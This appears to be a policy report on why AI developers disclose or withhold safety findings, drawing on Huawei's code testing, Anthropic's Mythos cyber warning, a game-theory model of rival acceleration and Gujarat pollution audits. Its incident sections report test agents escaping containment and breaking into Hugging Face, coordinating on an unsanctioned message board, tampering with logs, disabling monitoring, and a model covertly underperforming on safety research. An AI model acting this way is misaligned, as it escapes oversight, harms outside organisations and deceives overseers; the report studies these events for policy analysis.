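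In May 2020 the US Commerce Department tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer obtain chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then changed its advice, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components and British testers could not be confident in their assessments of the new designs. On 14 July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by 2027.

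The sanctions therefore explain the timing of the ban much better than the defects do. They may not be the whole explanation, because the government was already under pressure from the Trump administration, which had lobbied hard for a ban, and from the 38 Conservative members of Parliament who had rebelled over Huawei in March. The sanctions gave ministers who wanted to change course a technical reason to do so without admitting that their January decision had been wrong.

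The board's reports probably mattered less directly. They gave Huawei's opponents evidence from the company's own code, which Huawei could not dismiss as American propaganda. Because the testers could already give only limited assurance, they could also accept little further uncertainty. If the centre had reported excellent software for ten years, its experts might have been willing to say that they could also cope with new chips. But Australia had excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018 without running such a centre, so a clean record might only have delayed the British ban.

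Huawei's first years in Banbury could encourage other companies to open their code to testers. The testing centre there was an important reason Huawei kept selling in Britain for about a decade while suspicion of it grew elsewhere. The testers also gave Huawei expert advice on flaws in its code, although the company was slow to act on it.

The comparison with Huawei's rivals is less encouraging, because they had shown the public less and then gained the business that Huawei lost. Ericsson and Nokia had no equivalent centre in Britain, and no official board published yearly accounts of the defects in their code. A senior British official, who was in a good position to know, said that Huawei's engineering was worse than that of its competitors, but outsiders could read the evidence only for Huawei. The finding that the defects were not sabotage also did not protect Huawei when the decision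 depended on its nationality and its access to American chips.

An AI developer would have good reason to make three requests before accepting a similar arrangement: that its rivals face the same tests, that it get time to fix what the testers find, and that it receive a written list of the findings that could lead to exclusion. A government could agree to all of this and still change its mind for other reasons. DeepSeek has even less to gain from such an offer in Washington, because no inspection can change where its models come from.

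## Can a warning about a dangerous capability speed up a rival?

Neither Huawei nor GSK had any reason to make its results look worse than they were, because the defects that British testers found in Huawei's code and the failed trials of GSK's paroxetine could only count against the companies. Capability findings are different because a result that raises safety concerns can also make the product look good. A developer may therefore be tempted to exaggerate a danger as well as to hide it. Even an accurate warning may do some harm if it shows competitors how far ahead the developer is and they hurry to catch up.

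### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

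Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. But in the announcement, Anthropic also reported that the model had the highest scores of any model so far on a range of coding tests, and listed the prices partners would pay once the free use ran out. Someone who read the announcement for safety information would also have learned that Anthropic probably had the best coding model in the world.

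Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed Mythos in an interview for Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Ding quotes him as calling Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". Altman runs one of Anthropic's main competitors, so he had an obvious reason to play down the warning.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, had less at stake. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code for him. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team agreed with only one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concludes that the hype was "primarily marketing", though he also writes that modern AI tools in general find flaws far better than older software did. Curl was a hard test for Mythos because other AI tools had already led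 to at least 200 fixes in curl's code over the previous months.

### How much of the warning was accurate

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were genuine. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

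The British government's AI Security Institute also found the model unusually capable. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

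The evidence of exaggeration is mainly about severity. The model rated all 1,752 flaws high or critical, but the reviewers agreed on only 62.4%. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) later looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, and some maintainers may be lenient about their own code, but the gap is large.

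Something similar happened to curl again in November, when an Anthropic scanning service, which may not use Mythos, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. The service had rated all but one of the 45 as low severity, so this time it exaggerated by calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities.

Repairs were slow. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. For flaws of all severities, the figure was 97 out of 1,596, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic reasonably explained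 that most reports were recent and that some overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down. But about five months into the project, Garrity found only 202 of the 2,736 findings in Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed, while the company's dashboard listed 421.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its secret findings so that outsiders could check them later. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. Once a flaw is public, outsiders can confirm that Anthropic had described it in April, but until then they cannot tell whether it is serious.

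The evidence is against Altman if he meant that Anthropic had invented the danger. He had a better case if he meant that the warning also promoted the product and exaggerated many of the flaws. Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, which suggests that it believed its warning, although scarcity can also make a product more attractive. Two months later, it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release (Nolan, 2026).

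In April Anthropic stressed how dangerous its model's abilities were, and in June it stressed how minor Amazon's jailbreak was. Both claims may be correct, since the first was about what the model could do and the second was about how much of that the jailbreak had exposed, but both also suited the company. Officials should probably expect developers to be more forthcoming about capability findings, at least those that impress customers, than about failures of their safeguards.

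### What a rival can infer from a true warning

Ding leaves exaggeration aside and asks what a competitor does with a warning that is certainly true. Events in the model happen in this order:

1. A laboratory tests its AI system. It learns whether it has proof of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and how much a report would cost to prepare.
2. If it has proof, it publishes a warning or stays silent. The warning proves the danger but does not directly reveal how advanced the laboratory is.
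3. Defenders respond to a warning, for example by patching software, which makes an accident less likely.
4. A rival sees the warning or the silence. It then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up its next project, which makes an accident more likely.

In the worked example, one evaluation in five produces proof of danger, and 70% of those come from advanced laboratories. If the laboratory is advanced, the rival gains 10 by speeding up, because it may still catch up and win the market. Otherwise it gains nothing. In either case, speeding up lowers its payoff by 3, and by another 3 in expected harm once it knows the danger is real. So after a warning, speeding up is worthwhile only if there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced.

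The laboratory gains 4 from reporting, including its own benefit from the lower risk of an accident and any reward. Preparing the report lowers its payoff by anything from 0 to 12, with every amount equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, while a less advanced one loses only 1. If the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning is x, an advanced laboratory reports when preparing the report lowers its payoff by less than 4 − 3x, and a less advanced one when it does so by less than 4 − x.

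If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would report a third of their dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories would send 70% of the warnings, so the rival would do better by speeding up. But if it always sped up, many advanced laboratories would go quiet and send only 44% of the warnings, and speeding up would no longer pay. The outcome settles where advanced laboratories send exactly 60% of them:

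0.7(4 − 3x) / [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6

This gives an x of about 0.61, so a warning triggers acceleration about 61% of the time. Advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings, and less advanced ones report 28%. If a report would cost 3 to prepare, a less advanced laboratory publishes it, but an advanced one with the same evidence of danger does not.

Now suppose that a laboratory can also report confidentially to defenders, without the rival finding out. Fewer defenders hear about the danger, so the return falls from 4 to 3.75. An advanced laboratory will still warn publicly as long as 4 − 3x is at least 3.75, so x can be at most about 8%. If the rival sped up more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Only less advanced laboratories would then warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to speed up in response.

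The confidential channel therefore cuts the chance that a rival speeds up after a public warning from 61% to 8%. Counting both public and confidential reports, advanced laboratories now report 31% of their dangerous findings and other laboratories report 33%. The chance of an accident falls by 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.02 when laboratories can only warn in public. Both reductions are small compared with the 3.6% chance of an accident in the example when nobody warns.

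### When rewards backfire

Of the return of 4 in the example, 0.75 comes from the lower risk of an accident and 3.25 is an outside reward. Changing the reward, with public warnings only, gives these results:

| Reward for reporting | Advanced laboratories report | Others report | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
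| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a reward, a laboratory warns only if its own benefit from a lower accident risk outweighs what it loses by warning. The laboratory and its rival would suffer from the same accident, so any warning given on this basis also makes the world safer. But the laboratory stays silent too often, because it ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else. A moderate reward prompts some of the warnings it would otherwise withhold.

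A larger reward also leads more advanced laboratories to issue warnings, and the rival responds by speeding up more often. In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a speed-up raises it by 4. The average warning therefore raises the chance of an accident once more than three quarters of warnings lead to a speed-up, which happens at a reward of about 4.2. If the laboratory stood to lose enough from an accident, it would already warn often enough, and any reward would increase the risk.

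Officials could easily miss the harm. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 60% as the reward rises from zero to a fairly large amount, because the rival's response keeps it there. An official who checked that the warnings were still true and came from the same mix of laboratories would see nothing wrong. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with complete test records that an oversight body holds in confidence.

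Safe harbours and publicity also count as rewards in the model. So if a warning is good marketing, a developer may publish it even when it makes an accident more likely. Publicity also makes confidential reporting less attractive by comparison, since a confidential report attracts no customers. In the example, if publicity raised the return on a public warning from 4 to 5 and left the confidential return at 3.75, the chance of acceleration would be 42% instead of 8%. A government that wants to encourage reporting should reward a confidential report at least as much as a public one. If the two rewards are equal, the chance stays at 8% however large they are.

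### What the result depends on

The model is theoretical. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate it, so the 61% and 8% are not estimates of how OpenAI or any other company behaves.

The most important assumption is that proof of danger is also strong evidence of progress. If only half of the dangerous findings in the example came from advanced laboratories, the rival would never speed up after a warning. The rival must also believe that it can still catch up. If the lead were too big to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to warn more often. Some other assumptions matter less. For example, the costs of reporting need not be spread evenly, and speeding up may be more expensive for some rivals than for others.

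The model fits the Mythos warning only loosely. Anthropic published its test scores with the warning, so OpenAI did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning itself. An advanced laboratory that stays silent about a danger may still advertise its scores. The model also allows only one decision by one rival, while real developers watch each other constantly.

There is little evidence about how rivals respond in practice. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives security professionals access to its models. But the programme had been running since February, and helping defenders is not the risky acceleration in the model. Ding acknowledges that we cannot tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI did report starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days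 of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So news of a rival's progress can quickly change OpenAI's plans, at least when no safety risk is involved.

OpenAI might have caught up even without the warning. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than Britain's AI Security Institute had expected from past trends in hacking ability. Large models take months to develop, so OpenAI had probably started work on GPT-5.5 well before April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If rivals were already that close, the warning could have sped them up only slightly.

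### Telling defenders in confidence

Two years before the Mythos warning, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a confidential channel for reporting dangerous capabilities. They adapted the idea from the way people report software flaws and developed it through interviews with 66 experts. Anyone who finds one, whether a developer, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, such as the agency responsible for the threatened systems. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, hear about the capability.

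One of their imagined cases closely resembles that of Mythos Preview. A leading company finds, partway through training, that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the cybersecurity agency CISA. The government and the company then use the model to strengthen the systems at risk.

In the real case, Anthropic talked to US officials but did much of the coordinator's work itself. It chose which defenders would get the model, and many of them had been using it for several weeks before the public announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such projects. By October it had created three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, but Anthropic still decided who qualified.

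The American government has adopted parts of the idea in a different form. The proposal called for stronger reporting requirements and for named agencies with a duty to act on the reports. It would have built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 gives officials a confidential way to learn about a capability through early access and classified testing, but developers do not have to grant the access.

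Information shared through a confidential channel may also be hard to keep from rivals. Ding's result holds only if the rival learns nothing, but in AI the most useful defenders are often rivals. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were launch partners in Project Glasswing, and all three companies build AI models. A coordinator could leave such companies out, but then some of the world's most widely used software would stay unprotected for longer. Secrecy also becomes impractical as the number of defenders grows. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion, and Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need tools of this kind.

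Confidentiality also does not protect a developer from the government that receives its report. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that companies have reasons not to report to government and may fear that vague definitions will leave their reports without legal protection. Their list of possible responses to a dangerous capability includes new export controls and a pause in deployment. A developer that reports confidentially could therefore lose its market even if no competitor learns of its progress.

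## Are AI developers reporting less because disclosure is costly?

A developer that fears an export control or a lawsuit has a reason to say less about what its tests find. Whether AI developers have actually responded in this way is a factual question, and any of these patterns would be evidence that they have:

- A developer publishes fewer findings, or vaguer ones, after a government penalises it or a competitor.
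- Its internal records contain worse results than its public reports.
- It drops a test, or runs it less thoroughly, when a bad result could bring restrictions.

Each pattern could also have an innocent cause. A developer might publish fewer findings because its models have improved, or drop a test because every model now passes it. So it matters when the change happened and whether a government would act on the missing findings. Timing is hard to use as evidence so far because the main penalties are recent. The order against Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and California's suit against OpenAI is less than three weeks old.

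### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, with their usual safeguards turned off. AI agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint California later filed (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

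| Date in 2026 | Who | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| Late July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A 23-page report from Hugging Face and a seven-point update from OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A fuller report, which also covered damage to its own research systems |
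| Late August | METR and Redwood Research | An independent account of how the agents behaved |
| September | OpenAI | Six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control |

OpenAI's admission on 21 July is only weak evidence of candour, because the company had little chance of keeping the incident secret. OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI knew about it. However, OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the incident (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also praised OpenAI's help with the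 investigation (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

OpenAI released the details slowly. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the admission, and the company then promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). When Hugging Face published a 23-page report, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own earlier post, although it had contributed to the Hugging Face report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's own report followed five weeks after the admission. The company may have been slow because it feared lawsuits, or because it was still reading the logs of hundreds of agents.

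OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate at its offices for a total of six days, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state in the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports the team's unflattering findings that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that some had tried to tamper with logs. But OpenAI had set the period in scope, 7 to 13 July, and the team looked mostly at that week.

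### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The most direct evidence that a developer published less than it knew comes from California. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI may have published only the incidents it thought would become public anyway. It may also have left out minor ones, or ones it had not finished investigating. OpenAI says it notified the organisations its agents had affected, so the 27 could be mainly incidents that affected outsiders. Choosing between these explanations would require the full list, with the date and severity of each incident.

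California says it could not get that list. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and cited its technical report and the independent one as signs of openness. No court has yet tested either account.

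If Bonta's account is right, it is good evidence that OpenAI became guarded once it was under investigation. Most companies facing a lawsuit would do the same on their lawyers' advice, however much they normally tell the public.

### Do the penalties punish the conduct or the disclosure?

The authorities say they are acting on what the developers did. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta saying of the models at a press conference, "OpenAI tested them without adequate monitoring and controls." In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) had issued a subpoena over the company's lack of oversight and safeguards, and Alabama had joined a coalition of states that wrote to OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General, another member, described OpenAI's test as badly managed.

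Bonta's complaint covers what OpenAI said as well as what it did. He alleges that the company misled the public by promising strong safeguards it did not have, and that it withheld information from his office. He does not treat honest admissions as wrongdoing. In principle, California law should therefore penalise concealment more than candour.

A developer's lawyers could still conclude that publishing safety findings is risky, because Bonta built part of his case on OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that Bonta cited an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report, published a month later, that found more capable models harder to supervise. Both gave the state evidence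 it might not have obtained otherwise. The lawsuit's claim about misleading promises could also make developers vaguer about their safeguards, since a company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception.

Even if a regulator punishes only the conduct, a developer may gain by staying silent, because the regulator often cannot see the conduct until somebody reports it. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a developer $10 million and being caught hiding one costs $40 million. Hiding is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one in four. The Hugging Face break-in was almost certain to be discovered, so admitting it was clearly the better choice. For an incident confined to the developer's own computers, the chance might be one in 20, and the expected cost of silence would be only $2 million. Issuing a subpoena for every incident raises the chance of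 discovery, and may be the most useful thing California has done for honest reporting so far.

The size of the penalty in California is uncertain. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

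### The European Commission's requests

Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI then voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office has had the power to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of the most powerful models since 2 August.

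On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, The Next Web reported in August.

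Bloomberg's sources largely agreed with the American states that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the law applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the two companies may pay no fine, but they will have spent months answering questions about incidents they disclosed themselves.

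Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The Commission's reported plan fits that warning, since both companies it targets had disclosed their incidents. But they are also the two companies publicly known to have broken into other organisations in this way, so their conduct would explain the choice equally well.

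A fair comparison would need a developer that had a similar record but did not disclose it, and there may be some. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though many may have been much less serious. OpenAI also complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

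Staying silent has not fully protected the other companies. In November, four advocacy groups sued five developers, including Google, Meta and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But the four smaller incidents that the groups list at the start of the complaint, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police, all involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. News organisations had covered all four, and opponents have less to cite against a developer whose incidents never become public.

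### Gaps in the published evaluations

Besides reporting incidents, most developers publish the results of planned safety evaluations when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card or model card. Two reviews from 2025 found serious gaps in these documents.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examines whether developers gave results from both before and after adding safeguards. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus with its safeguards off, and answers 2 with them on. Readers need the first result to know how much a jailbreak could expose, and the second to judge whether the safeguards make the model fit to release.

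| Developer and model | What the developer had published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results before and after safeguards, with scores and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results for a version that seldom refused, but none after safeguards |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Dangerous-capability results after safeguards only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, which did not specify the version tested |
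| DeepSeek, V3 | No safety evaluation in the model card |

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that developers rarely explained why their results meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still placed the model below the company's high-risk threshold, without stating which scores would have crossed it. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, but no human scores to compare them with.

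Stein-Perlman also gives examples of weak elicitation. On one set of hacking tests, other researchers raised the score of Meta's model from 5% to 100% by running the tests better. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be correct, but its test could not support that conclusion. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, while METR had got 0.51 from an older version. Anthropic noted that these scores were not directly comparable.

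Test results also depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model managed it once in ten tries, but later allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks. This change visibly made the safety test easier for the developer to pass. Google DeepMind did the opposite when it recalculated one model's score to allow several attempts, which raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

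These weaknesses mostly made models look less dangerous than they were. A developer worried about restrictions might want that result, but it is weak evidence of motive, because poor elicitation almost always makes a model look weaker, whoever runs the test. Stein-Perlman also describes the elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because public information does not allow a systematic analysis.

The dates are a bigger problem for the theory, because all of these reports came out before the Fable 5 order and so cannot be a response to it. But a bad result could already bring extra requirements in 2025. Anthropic, for example, had committed to stronger safeguards for any model that might help with biological weapons, and it applied them to Claude Opus 4 but not to the weaker Sonnet 4. Developers may have weakened their tests to avoid such requirements, or they may have tested badly for other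 reasons.

The two reviews also can't show how developers report now, because the models they cover are several generations old. Some practices have clearly improved. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published test scores for Mythos before releasing it, and let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems, where the researcher found several new weaknesses. But the paper also describes little outside oversight of the models that developers use internally, and no standard way of reporting on them. Auditing the 2026 system cards with Bowen and colleagues' questions would show whether the gaps have narrowed or grown since the penalties began.

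### Damaging results that developers published anyway

On 4 November 2026, during California's investigation, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers could not find the exact cause.

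This is strong evidence against the idea that developers hide whatever embarrasses them, because OpenAI's own staff had noticed the problem and there is no sign that an outsider was about to expose it. The October report on agents that could disable monitoring is perhaps even better evidence, because it disclosed a weakness in the controls that the state was investigating.

The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, which CBS News described in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, deserve less weight. By then Alabama had issued its subpoena and the coalition of states had demanded transparency, so OpenAI could expect officials to find out about some of the incidents. Announcing them first let the company describe them in its own words.

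Publishing bad news also benefits developers by giving them credibility with researchers and customers, and it can help other laboratories find the same fault. So a developer may publish a result that interests scientists and carries little legal risk, but withhold one that could shut it out of a market. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, for example, harmed nobody outside OpenAI. Outsiders would learn more from knowing which findings OpenAI considered publishing but withheld.

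### Haste, cost, secrecy and danger

Developers' reports can be thin for reasons unrelated to penalties. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Many also have to share a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out large tests. Computing costs are rising too. When a client asked one company to build a harder hacking test, the company found that it would need to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

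Haste and cost can explain missing tests, but developers have some control over both. A company that allows four days for outside testing may be in a hurry, or may prefer that the testers find little. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on access that developers grant voluntarily and "have to stay on their good side". Outside testers may therefore soften their reports for fear of losing access, even if the developer never asks them to.

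Commercial secrecy and the danger of misuse explain other omissions. Charnock and colleagues point out that publishing the share of computing power that goes to internal models would reveal a developer's research strategy and might prompt rivals to speed up. Publishing details of the developer's monitoring could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, evade it. Developers could still share most of this information in confidence with regulators and trusted outsiders. The paper also recognises that a developer that admits to giving its models a lot of autonomy could attract regulatory scrutiny, even if it does so in confidence, but it gives no example of a developer that held something back for this reason.

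These explanations fit the missing thresholds less well. A sentence stating which test score would count as dangerous takes almost no effort to write, gives attackers no useful instructions and reveals little to competitors. But it would commit the developer to act when a model reached that score. A plausible explanation is that developers want to avoid this commitment, a motive close to the fear of restrictions. But they may also simply not know where to set the thresholds, since it is hard to know how a score on a biology test translates into real help for a criminal.

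### How strong is the case?

There is good evidence that disclosure now carries legal risk. OpenAI's reports have appeared in a state's lawsuit against it, and two developers that disclosed escapes may soon face formal investigations. The evidence that developers report less as a result is much weaker. None of these reviews, lawsuits and news stories isolates the effect of a penalty on what a developer tests or publishes, so they can't show that penalties reduce reporting. Even so, developers probably withhold some findings for this reason, because the incentive is strong and outsiders rarely find out.

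A researcher could test the idea better by comparing topics within each developer's reports. The penalties of 2026 have mostly concerned hacking and loss of control, while poor scores for factual accuracy have brought no comparable restrictions. If reports became less detailed on the penalised topics after June 2026 but not on the others, haste would be an unlikely cause, because a rushed launch should affect every topic. Developers might still have withheld details because publishing them would be dangerous, a risk that is also greatest for hacking. The researcher could partly rule this out by counting only items that don't help attackers, such as the number of tests run, the time allowed for them and the score that the developer would consider dangerous.

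## Does it help to have someone else do the testing?

Outside testers can make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but many depend on that company for their next job. The best evidence on how to deal with this conflict comes from factories in western India, where economists changed auditors' incentives and measured the effects.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picked and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases. The rules allowed the state pollution board to strike off an auditor for a false report and close a plant that filed no audit. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while an audit of a typical textile factory should have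 cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system with the pollution board's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants kept the ordinary system, and the researchers made three changes for the rest:

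- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.

In the second year, the auditors' fee also depended on their accuracy. Those whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

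Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were false passes. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms.

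Plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. Water pollution fell much more than air pollution, and the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

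The pollution board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was just above the limit. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk of these penalties, and they responded by cutting their pollution. Severe penalties did not prevent honest reporting here, because the plants no longer controlled the reports.

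The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone, because a fixed fee would not stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. They have weaker evidence on the separate effects of two changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently faced a re-check became more accurate even at plants under the ordinary system.

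The pollution board added random assignment to its audit rules in 2015. Two years of data cannot show whether the auditors' honesty would last, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Who chooses, pays and re-checks an AI evaluator?

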